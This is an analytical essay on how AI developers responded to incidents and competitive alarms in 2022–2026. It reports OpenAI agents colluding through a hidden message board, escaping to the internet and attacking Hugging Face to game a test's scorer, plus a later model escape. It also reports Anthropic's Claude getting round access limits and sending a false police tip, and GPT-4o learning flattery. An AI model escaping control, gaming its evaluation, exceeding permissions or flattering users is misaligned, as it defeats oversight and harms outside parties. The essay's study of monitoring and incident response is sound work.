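American reactors became much more reliable in the two decades after the Three Mile Island accident. By the industry's figures, a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. A reactor shuts itself down when something moves outside safe limits, so fewer shutdowns usually mean fewer problems. No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since that accident.

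INPO can't take all the credit for this. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered major changes to training, control rooms and emergency plans after the accident. Operators gained experience, and owners closed some of the worst plants. Shutdowns also cost money, so companies had a commercial reason to prevent them. Because every operator joined INPO, researchers have no similar American plants outside it to compare with its members.

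INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting it to change. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on having a government regulator behind it.

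Critics object that people living near a plant can't find out its grade. The secrecy also prevents independent researchers from testing whether low grades predict trouble, or whether INPO is too lenient with the companies that fund it. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them, partly because companies might otherwise stop sharing such information voluntarily.

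Confidential inspections also failed to prevent a serious lapse at Davis-Besse. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving less than half an inch of metal to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had detected the damage. The owner later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million.

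### When a company can be safer and more secretive

INPO's record suggests that companies can become safer while telling the public very little. The plants kept information from the public but let in inspectors they didn't control, who put their findings in writing and had ways to press for repairs. By contrast, a company that cancels its breach report keeps the findings from the public and from many of its own staff. For an AI company, the important questions are whether a written record exists and whether someone independent reads it and can force a change.

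AI developers would find it harder than nuclear companies did to share their mistakes through a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). When INPO was founded in 1979, most nuclear companies had a local monopoly, so they could describe their mistakes to one another without losing customers. AI companies compete directly, and an honest account of how a model failed could reveal how the company trained it. Using inspectors who don't work for a rival could reduce that risk, but the people best qualified to inspect often work for one.

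AI executives would also have to believe that an accident at one company would turn the public against the whole industry. That would give them a reason to inspect one another strictly, which they would lack if they expected a rival's accident to send customers their way. Their staff would also need to feel safe talking to inspectors, and they may be hard to convince after OpenAI fired three researchers in a matter that included work with an outside evaluator.

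## OpenAI before and after its models attacked Hugging Face in 2026

People who worry about AI have long disagreed about whether a warning shot, such as an AI accident, would change anyone's behavior. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, doubted it in 2022. He pointed out that governments hadn't banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even after Covid-19 had killed millions of people. If they wouldn't do that after a pandemic, he argued, they were unlikely to handle AI sensibly after an AI accident.

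Soares was writing mainly about governments. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, the head of another safety group, Redwood Research, raised a similar doubt about companies. He thought that even a company that caught its AI trying to escape might carry on, though he often met people who expected a developer to slow down or withdraw a model if someone showed that it was dangerously misaligned. People who are more hopeful can point to the nuclear companies that set up their own inspectors within a year of Three Mile Island, though those companies acted only after half a reactor core had melted.

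In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some of their safeguards switched off. Hundreds of AI agents that were supposed to work separately began to cooperate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, mostly to try to cheat on the test.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026). It had already had several smaller warnings, but they had changed very little.

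### Warnings before the attack

Months before the attack, two employees emailed OpenAI's top executives that they were worried nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) is based partly on the employees' messages.

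These employees had identified a real weakness. OpenAI had software that read its models' step-by-step reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on the tests in which the attack began. Still, executives at a large company get many warnings, and reporters who look back after a disaster will find the ones that came true.

Staff then noticed the agents misbehaving at least three times before the break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

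| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July 5 incident didn't know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
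| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal system, which had crashed | Staff repaired the system, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Someone or something was misusing credentials inside OpenAI's network | Staff began stopping tests, and the next day linked the agents to Hugging Face |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13 came from tests that began on July 7, so stopping the June test wouldn't have directly prevented the break-in. But stopping it might have made someone ask why supposedly isolated agents were writing to one another. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, yet eight days later the leaders in charge of the next incident didn't know it existed.

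OpenAI wasn't yet alarmed when these failures happened, so fear can't explain them. Information was already getting stuck between teams, and the company was already settling arguments in favor of release dates. A researcher who began studying OpenAI in August could easily have blamed alarm for habits the company already had in May.

The July 5 crash also shows why people learn so little from near misses. NASA had classed the Atlantis flight as a success, and OpenAI's staff similarly classed the crash as a security fault, fixed the fault and went back to work. OpenAI later admitted that misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so it may not be obvious which team should deal with it.

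### From disclosure to the 30-minute rule

OpenAI told the public on July 21, a day after it linked the attack to its models. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had carried out the attack, and that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". A week later it added that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model, and that agents had also got into four accounts on other services.

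Uber had hidden its breach for a year, so OpenAI's one day is impressive, but OpenAI had less choice than Uber. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16 and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to keep quiet would have had to count on neither Hugging Face nor the FBI tracing the attack.

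The first statement also left out the signs from May and June. On July 23 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the company was still investigating (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). Two days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). Waiting for the facts was defensible, since OpenAI's early account of the agents' aims turned out to be too simple.

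Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes a well-known OpenAI researcher, who posts online as Roon, as seeming "spooked".

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. During the pause, engineers strengthened the research systems and attacked them to look for weaknesses. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it collected evidence from smaller ones, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It called the cost and the delay significant but gave no figures for either.

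Microsoft's halt in 2002 was broader than OpenAI's. Microsoft stopped all Windows development for 10 weeks, while OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks, and only for some of its models.

OpenAI then expanded its monitoring, which had covered most of its staff's use of coding agents and many training runs, but not the cybersecurity tests. The company now required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For models in the class of Astra, its next release, it required monitoring for every use of tools.

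Under the 30-minute rule, the most severe monitor alerts page security staff and researchers at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when staff needed a reason to stop a test.

Suppose OpenAI gets 20 severe alerts in a month, and two of them are real. If responders can rule out 12 of the false ones in half an hour, they will pause the other eight activities, six of them needlessly. OpenAI would have to accept those six pauses to catch the two real problems quickly. Managers who grow tired of needless pauses could press for a narrower definition of "severe", and the rule would then apply to fewer alerts even though nobody had repealed it. Outsiders would need to know how many alerts OpenAI classes as severe each month, and how many pauses follow.

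### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own.

OpenAI had planned for the three investigators to spend two days on its premises at the end of July. After they raised questions and pointed out gaps in their data, it invited them back twice, for six days in all. They had thought a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages referred to a stage in some project, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent directing many of the others. Greenblatt said that their understanding of the episode "shifted greatly" on that visit, when they got much fuller data.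 Although they were well qualified, they would probably have published a misleading account if OpenAI had kept to its original plan.

METR concluded that OpenAI's models broke in mainly to find out how the test would be scored, so that they could fool the scorer. This corrected OpenAI's statement in July that the models broke in to get the answers to the test.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. METR said that, apart from the cuts it noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI did limit direct quotes from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the investigators' private version had more than 100.

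METR's staff also had reason to be afraid, because METR could return only if a company invited it. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they acknowledged that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

The amount of material was also a problem. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and there were about 1,300 very long transcripts. The investigators gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

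In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for inviting respected researchers but object that the company chose the investigators, decided what they saw and never let them use the unreleased model that drove most of the attack. Greenblatt himself half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Cotra said nobody should have to depend on companies to volunteer for this kind of scrutiny.

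Some of the restrictions have a commercial explanation. OpenAI gave intellectual property as its reason for several of the cuts, and a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* suspected that the company mainly wanted to protect research secrets about the unreleased model.

The largest gap is that nobody from outside examined how the company had behaved, and trade secrets are a weaker reason for that one. The investigators' seven questions were all about the models and the test, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope. An outsider could ask why on-call staff let the June test continue, or whom the team that noticed the message board in May had told, without learning anything about how OpenAI trains a model. The nuclear industry's inspectors spend about two weeks at a plant watching people work, whereas METR's investigators spent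 six days, mostly studying what the models had written.

A lack of time may be part of the reason, since three people could barely cover the agents in six days. OpenAI said it was separately reviewing its handling of such incidents, but it is conducting that review itself.

### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress asked about OpenAI's conduct, with limited success. On August 10, Representative Casar's office sent OpenAI a letter with a list of questions and a request for logs of the incident. In the letter, the office noted that the UK AI Security Institute, in its own tests, had seen agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol take two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services.

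OpenAI replied on August 31, pointing to a conference presentation, its blog post and the published reports. In a second letter, Representative Casar's office (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and complained that the company hadn't released the logs. Publishing raw logs could help attackers and expose Hugging Face's data. OpenAI could instead show them to officials in confidence, though a single member of Congress can't force it to.

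In a letter of September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked questions closer to what METR couldn't examine. It asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might be coordinating through other companies' sites, and why the company hadn't disclosed this. Researchers studying the hijacking of a German website had suggested that OpenAI knew about that case by June. The office also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had heard about the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The answers would show whether OpenAI's directors had any influence before the attack or only received briefings after it.

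### Three researchers lose their jobs

On October 1, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation and been working with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

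OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. A week later, the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, and OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called the matter a breach of trust. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but didn't specify them.

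*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the researchers' own explanations, which differ from OpenAI's and from one another's. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

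The three also denied telling a news site about concerns that OpenAI might find Astra hard to monitor. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or cutting its access.

The public can't tell who is right, and OpenAI and Korbak could be describing the same event. If he answered a question from METR that went beyond the agreed scope, OpenAI would call that mishandling information, while he would see it as doing his job. A helpful employee can more easily step outside the scope of an investigation when it is narrow.

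Whoever is right, the effect on other staff could be bad. They know that three colleagues who dealt with safety, two of them closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, lost their jobs within days, but not which act OpenAI considered unacceptable. The three said that colleagues had become afraid to speak, though people who have just lost their jobs have an interest in saying so. OpenAI has legitimate reasons not to discuss former employees in public. It could still publish a clear rule about what staff may tell an outside investigator, which would help the next person in Korbak's position without revealing anything about his case.

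### A recorder in a conference room

OpenAI's fear of theft had a real basis that autumn. On September 30, staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room. OpenAI concluded that an engineer had planted it, reported him to the FBI and fired him. Agents arrested him on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company said it had no sign that he had taken model weights, source code or customers' data. His reason for wanting the recordings isn't in the criminal complaint.

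OpenAI found the device the day before news of the three dismissals broke. The published accounts don't connect the two events, and the accusations are very different. But the coincidence shows how hard it is to judge a company's motives from outside. In one week, the same security department may have been dealing with a suspected spy and with researchers who had talked to an evaluator the company had invited. Managers who are frightened of a spy may have less patience with such researchers.

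### A second escape

On September 20, less than a month after OpenAI published its reports, another of its models, a research model in training, exploited a network setting that OpenAI had misconfigured and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring caught it, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, until it had finished an investigation and strengthened its defences on October 1. These details come from *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, which adds that OpenAI had already disclosed the incident before describing it again in November.

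The best evidence that the alarm changed OpenAI's behaviour comes from comparing its responses to similar events. In late May an agent reached the internet without permission, and the news didn't reach the people who needed it. On June 27 staff let a test continue. In July they resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal system. In September, after one model gained only limited access, the company stopped work on all its strongest models for a week and a half.

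The comparison is imperfect because the September model may have been more capable than the earlier ones, and because politicians and reporters were watching by then. Public attention would have pushed the company in the same direction as fear of another disaster.

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the system the company had built. Its monitors now covered most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that isolated computers alone couldn't contain a highly capable model. It also thought the most responsible course for now was to train its strongest models without a direct connection to the live internet.

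### How attention, control, openness and safety changed

Before July, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on coding work. Afterwards it covered training and testing too. OpenAI changed both its spending and its routines, unlike the newspapers that moved money but kept their old routines. Much of the new effort is still aimed at preventing another incident like July's. The company is training its models to stop when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from unknown agents and to stay within their permissions, all of which would have helped in July. OpenAI recognised that future incidents may look different. For example, a model could quietly give its developers bad advice without using a message board or an internet connection.

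OpenAI mostly wants to centralise the rules for responding to incidents: which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run. The power to stop a run moved down to whoever answers the page, so the change is less like threat rigidity than the technical report's heading about "centralizing" incident response suggests. It resembles the formal decentralisation that 't Hart and colleagues described, and gives responders the kind of authority that the junior police officers in Brussels lacked. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responded. The 30-minute rule would be hard to follow if responders feared losing their jobs over a needless pause, so what happens to the first people who stop something expensive will matter more than the rule's wording.

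OpenAI became more open in the summer, but its openness was harder to judge in the autumn. It published a 37-page report that included an admission that its staff had let the June test run on. Microsoft, by comparison, left an inaccurate explanation of its 2023 breach uncorrected for six months. But outsiders learned far more about OpenAI's agents than about its managers. The emails from the two worried employees reached the public through a newspaper, OpenAI kept the logs inside the company, and METR's main contact lost his job. OpenAI had also promised to let outside safety monitors work inside the company, and whether it keeps that promise, as the dismissed researchers urged, will be a fairer measure of its openness than another blog post.

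OpenAI's most impressive safety figures come from revisiting the July incident. When it gave its models the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, they were more than 100 times less likely to compromise its systems during the test. It also calculated that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Those results are encouraging, but they are likely to overstate how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to make it better at spotting exactly this behaviour. The September escape is a better test because it was a new event, and the monitors detected it. However, a model had still found a way out after a pause, a large repair effort and two long reports. OpenAI probably became quicker to catch this kind of behaviour, but there is much less evidence that its models became less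 likely to attempt it.

### Explanations other than fear

Ordinary confidentiality rules could account for the dismissals. Many companies would fire someone for reading an executive's email without permission or for sending a contractor information it wasn't supposed to have. One way to test this explanation is to check whether OpenAI has also dismissed product engineers for similar breaches. If it has been lenient with everyone except people who work with outside evaluators, the rules are not a good explanation.

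OpenAI was also secretive before its models attacked Hugging Face. It tightened access to its research in 2025 because it feared theft, so it might have reacted just as strictly to a leak in October 2026 if the attack had never happened.

Legal risk explains the gaps in the record better than the disclosures. The lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed would have hated a detailed public account of missed warnings. In a post quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins wrote that if he had committed a serious hacking crime, he would have had his lawyers announce it, not his marketing staff. He also pointed out that hacking laws generally require someone to have acted knowingly, which makes OpenAI's legal position unclear. That uncertainty would give the company a good reason to keep logs from Congress and to keep outsiders from asking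 which managers knew what in June.

Hutchins thought the July announcement was publicity first and an apology second. It did advertise the models' capabilities and invite security teams to apply for access. But publicity is a poor explanation for the August report, because customers are unlikely to be impressed that on-call staff recognised the problem and let it continue.

The training pause has at least two other possible causes. The first is that OpenAI needed to repair its systems. Agents had gained administrator access to part of its research network, and a company can't sensibly train its next model on systems that it hasn't finished repairing. The second is that OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The framework gave OpenAI the kind of safety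 target that Cyert and March's theory requires, and the company was in danger of missing it. OpenAI named both the attack and Astra as reasons for slowing down, so nobody can say how long it would have paused for the attack alone.

Even so, threat rigidity doesn't explain OpenAI's response that summer well. The company stopped training, invited investigators and extended their stay when they complained. According to the theory, a company that had put release dates ahead of warnings should have shut outsiders out and hurried to release its next model. The theory fits October better, when OpenAI appeared to become more guarded about sensitive information, possibly because its fear was by then partly about who was leaking its secrets rather than about what its own models might do.

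### What the warning shot moved

The attack had more effect on OpenAI than Shlegeris had feared a captured escape attempt would have. OpenAI's leaders didn't explain it away, and they accepted trade-offs they had refused when two employees asked for better monitoring. But it took harm to another company to make them respond this way. In May, June and early July, OpenAI had much of the same evidence about its agents, but no victim who might tell the public.

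OpenAI's response was also limited. It paused for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September, and by late November it had released both Astra and a successor. Jackson and Ford thought the first pause sensible whatever its motive, and criticised Anthropic for failing to respond to it. Shortly after the disclosure, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* observed that few people seemed ready to accept what the attack implied. Soares had doubted that a warning shot would produce limits that bind everyone. OpenAI could not resolve that doubt by acting alone, since a rival that did not share its fright could keep training through both pauses.

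## How AI developers reacted to rivals, theft and dangerous discoveries

OpenAI's alarm in the summer of 2026 was mostly about what its own models had done. AI companies have also been alarmed by a competitor's product, the risk of spies copying their work, and discoveries that could help attackers. Who made the decisions, what employees could see, and what outsiders learned varied a good deal with the cause.

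### Google's code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within weeks, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" because people might start asking a chatbot their questions instead of Google. Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, which carries New York Times reporting, describes more senior people making decisions. Google's two founders, who had left their daily roles in 2019, came back to review its AI strategy and approve plans. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, a panel of senior executives met to go through the products in development.

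Google also lowered some standards. Its internal plans still prioritized accuracy and safety for a chatbot in its search engine, but for other products the company would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output, not prevent it. *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI* quotes the Times on a fast-track "Green Lane" review, which pushed the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner.

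Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) is a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. It reports that Google scores each product in several categories before release. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the reviewers that a product might not need to reach 99% on fairness and that 80% or 85% could be enough, although child safety still had to score 100%.

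Google employees who tried Bard, the company's answer to ChatGPT, found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash. In February, one of them asked colleagues not to launch it, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai, who led the reviewers, overruled her team's judgement that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai said she had added to the team's list of risks and sent it to senior leaders, who chose a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. In both accounts, the reviewers could no longer stop a launch.

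Employees also found it harder to follow what Google was doing. The company kept the teams building new AI features apart and set new rules for the mailing lists where people had voiced doubts. Google said the rules were meant to reduce toxicity, but several employees thought they were a way to police speech. The alarm did make it easier for engineers to get access to the company's most advanced models, which had previously been a struggle.

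Some of these problems predated the code red. Google had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in 2020 and 2021, and most of its ethics reviews were voluntary. Some staff thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The errors that later made headlines were more embarrassing than deadly, such as a search feature's advice to eat glue and rocks.

Threat rigidity explains only part of what Google did. Control moved up the hierarchy and information narrowed, as the theory predicts, but Google also dropped its habit of holding its chatbots back. In *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), Pichai recalls that Google's chatbot still had a lot of problems when ChatGPT came out, and that Google would probably have launched one a few months later anyway. Taking more risk after falling behind fits prospect theory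 better.

Google also shared less with other researchers. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* describes a new policy of holding back papers until the company had used the findings in its products. Two years later its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Delaying a paper on how to build a better model does little harm to public safety, and may even slow the race. Delaying a paper on how models fail would do more harm, and a rule that covers anything "strategic" lets the company decide which kind a paper is.

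### OpenAI's code red

Three years later the roles had reversed. On December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google released its well-received Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a code red in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He delayed advertising and other projects to put more people and computing power into ChatGPT. The public learned of the memo from the press.

According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), Altman's memo asked for "better use of user signals", which are records of which answers people like. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT shows a user two answers to the same question, and engineers train the model towards the kind users choose.

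This method had already gone wrong with GPT-4o. OpenAI relied on it heavily for that model, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. The model was trained to give answers users preferred, and because many people enjoy flattery, it learned to flatter them. If 55 of 100 users prefer the flattering answer, a model trained hard to win these comparisons will learn to flatter nearly everyone, including the 45 who preferred something else. Some users became delusional during long conversations with GPT-4o, and families sued. OpenAI and some outside experts say it is still unclear how much the chatbot contributed.

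OpenAI said it had since adjusted its training to avoid giving user signals too much weight. Even so, a frightened company went back to a familiar technique that reliably raised its user numbers, which is close to what Staw, Sandelands and Dutton meant by a dominant response. The danger came from what the company trained the model to do, so full safety testing before release might not have removed it.

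The Journal also reported that executives overruled employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, to make it better, which might mean safer or just more capable. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped with the release but hadn't caused it, and that the new model had improved on "pretty much every dimension of safety". Selected customers had been testing it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the memo. There is no good evidence that OpenAI lowered a threshold or overruled a safety reviewer, as there is for Google.

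A code red also doesn't prove that a company is afraid. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had used the phrase before, when it wanted everyone to concentrate on one thing. In the spring of 2025 it had declared a "code orange" over flattery and put more resources into fixing it. In October it declared another code orange to speed up ChatGPT's growth. Within a few months, the company had used the same kind of alert for safety and then for a goal that competed with safety, so the target a chief executive names probably matters more than how urgent the memo sounds.

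### Fingerprint locks and tents

OpenAI was also worried about theft in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises a July Financial Times report, describes fingerprint scanners on sensitive laboratories, computers with no connection to outside networks, and stricter vetting of staff. Other internal systems could connect to the internet only with approval. Under a practice called "tenting", only employees admitted to a project could see its code and data or talk about it.

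The reports linked these measures to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model called R1 in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models to train R1. But some of the measures came before R1. In 2024, OpenAI had already restricted information about its o1 model, code-named "Strawberry", to selected staff. It had also already hired the security chief, Dane Stuckey, and appointed the retired general, Paul Nakasone, which the reports counted among the changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying* adds that OpenAI denied reacting to any one incident, and that US officials had been warning AI companies about Chinese espionage.

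The measures also don't match the alleged offence. Someone who distils a model asks it many questions through an ordinary account, which a fingerprint lock on a laboratory door doesn't prevent. Tents and offline computers protect the weights and research methods, which DeepSeek hadn't been accused of stealing. Either DeepSeek's success made OpenAI more anxious about theft in general, or the company was carrying out plans it already had.

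Developers have strong reasons to protect model weights. A company can't recall a stolen model or update its safeguards, and the thief can remove them. Tents also limit what a dishonest employee can take, even one who is allowed into the building. And theft would undermine any later decision to stop a dangerous project, as Paul Christiano argued. Keeping systems offline by default should also help contain a misbehaving model, although OpenAI's agents still reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face a year later.

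Employees complained that teams found it harder to cooperate and that development slowed. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said, adding that the company later got better at giving people access to the parts they needed.

Restricting access to a project may reduce internal criticism, but this is harder to see because people without access don't know what there is to criticise. Suppose each employee who can read about a project has a 1% chance of spotting a certain serious flaw. The chance that at least one of them spots it is about 95% if 300 people have access, but only 26% if 30 do. The real drop is probably smaller because the people who keep access know the project best, although they also have the most to gain from finishing it.

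Open discussion at Google did not stop the launch of Bard. Thousands of employees saw a plea not to launch it, and many agreed. The discussion helped mainly by leaving a record that reporters later obtained. A company that needs to restrict projects to approved staff can still give a few safety staff access to all of them and the right to delay a release. That would preserve more useful criticism than a mailing list that executives ignore.

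### A model Anthropic held back

Fear of a model's abilities produced a different kind of restriction. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it wouldn't offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

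Anthropic restricted access to the model but published a long account of its abilities and its misbehaviour in tests. This is reasonable when the danger lies in using the model, because a description of what it can do gives limited help to someone who wants to misuse it. The drawback is that Anthropic chose who could check the account, and most independent researchers couldn't.

In September, OpenAI planned a narrower restriction. It would release Astra broadly but limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public while assuring governments that their models were safe. A restricted release can help with both, because it suggests that the product is powerful and the company is careful. The caution may still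 be sincere, but these benefits mean that a company gives up less than it seems to by holding a model back.

### The incidents Anthropic went looking for

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The timing suggests that OpenAI's scare led Anthropic to check its records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

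Anthropic found three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for an outside review by METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for the review therefore exposed the gap before the reviewers had read anything.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. But Claude was checking other versions of Claude, and the first scan would miss any harm a model did without internet access.

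Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, described milder cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or a password-like token. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could download. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic told each agency and briefed the White House, but didn't name the agencies publicly. It said they had asked not to be named, and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems.

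More is publicly known about one case because the police talked about it. On July 18, a Claude model posing as someone with knowledge of an unsolved killing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Wilson (2026), in *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, reports that the tip did no apparent harm because it was filtered as spam. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Fortune reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

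Anthropic couldn't have disclosed the tip during the part of that delay before anyone there had noticed it. But its failure to notice sooner is a reason for concern about its monitoring, since a false tip could send detectives after an innocent person within hours.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for a model trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The software blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. In the cases it recognises, this is quicker than OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

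Tests without the internet are safer to run, but Anthropic may learn less from them. A model booking a flight on an imitation website may behave differently than it would on the real site, especially if it can tell that the site is fake. The company accepted worse information about its models in return for fewer accidents during testing, and that could matter later, when customers connect the same models to the real internet.

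### Weaknesses in the internet's codes

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had found two new attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private and shows who sent them. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a very widely used encryption method. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details at little risk.

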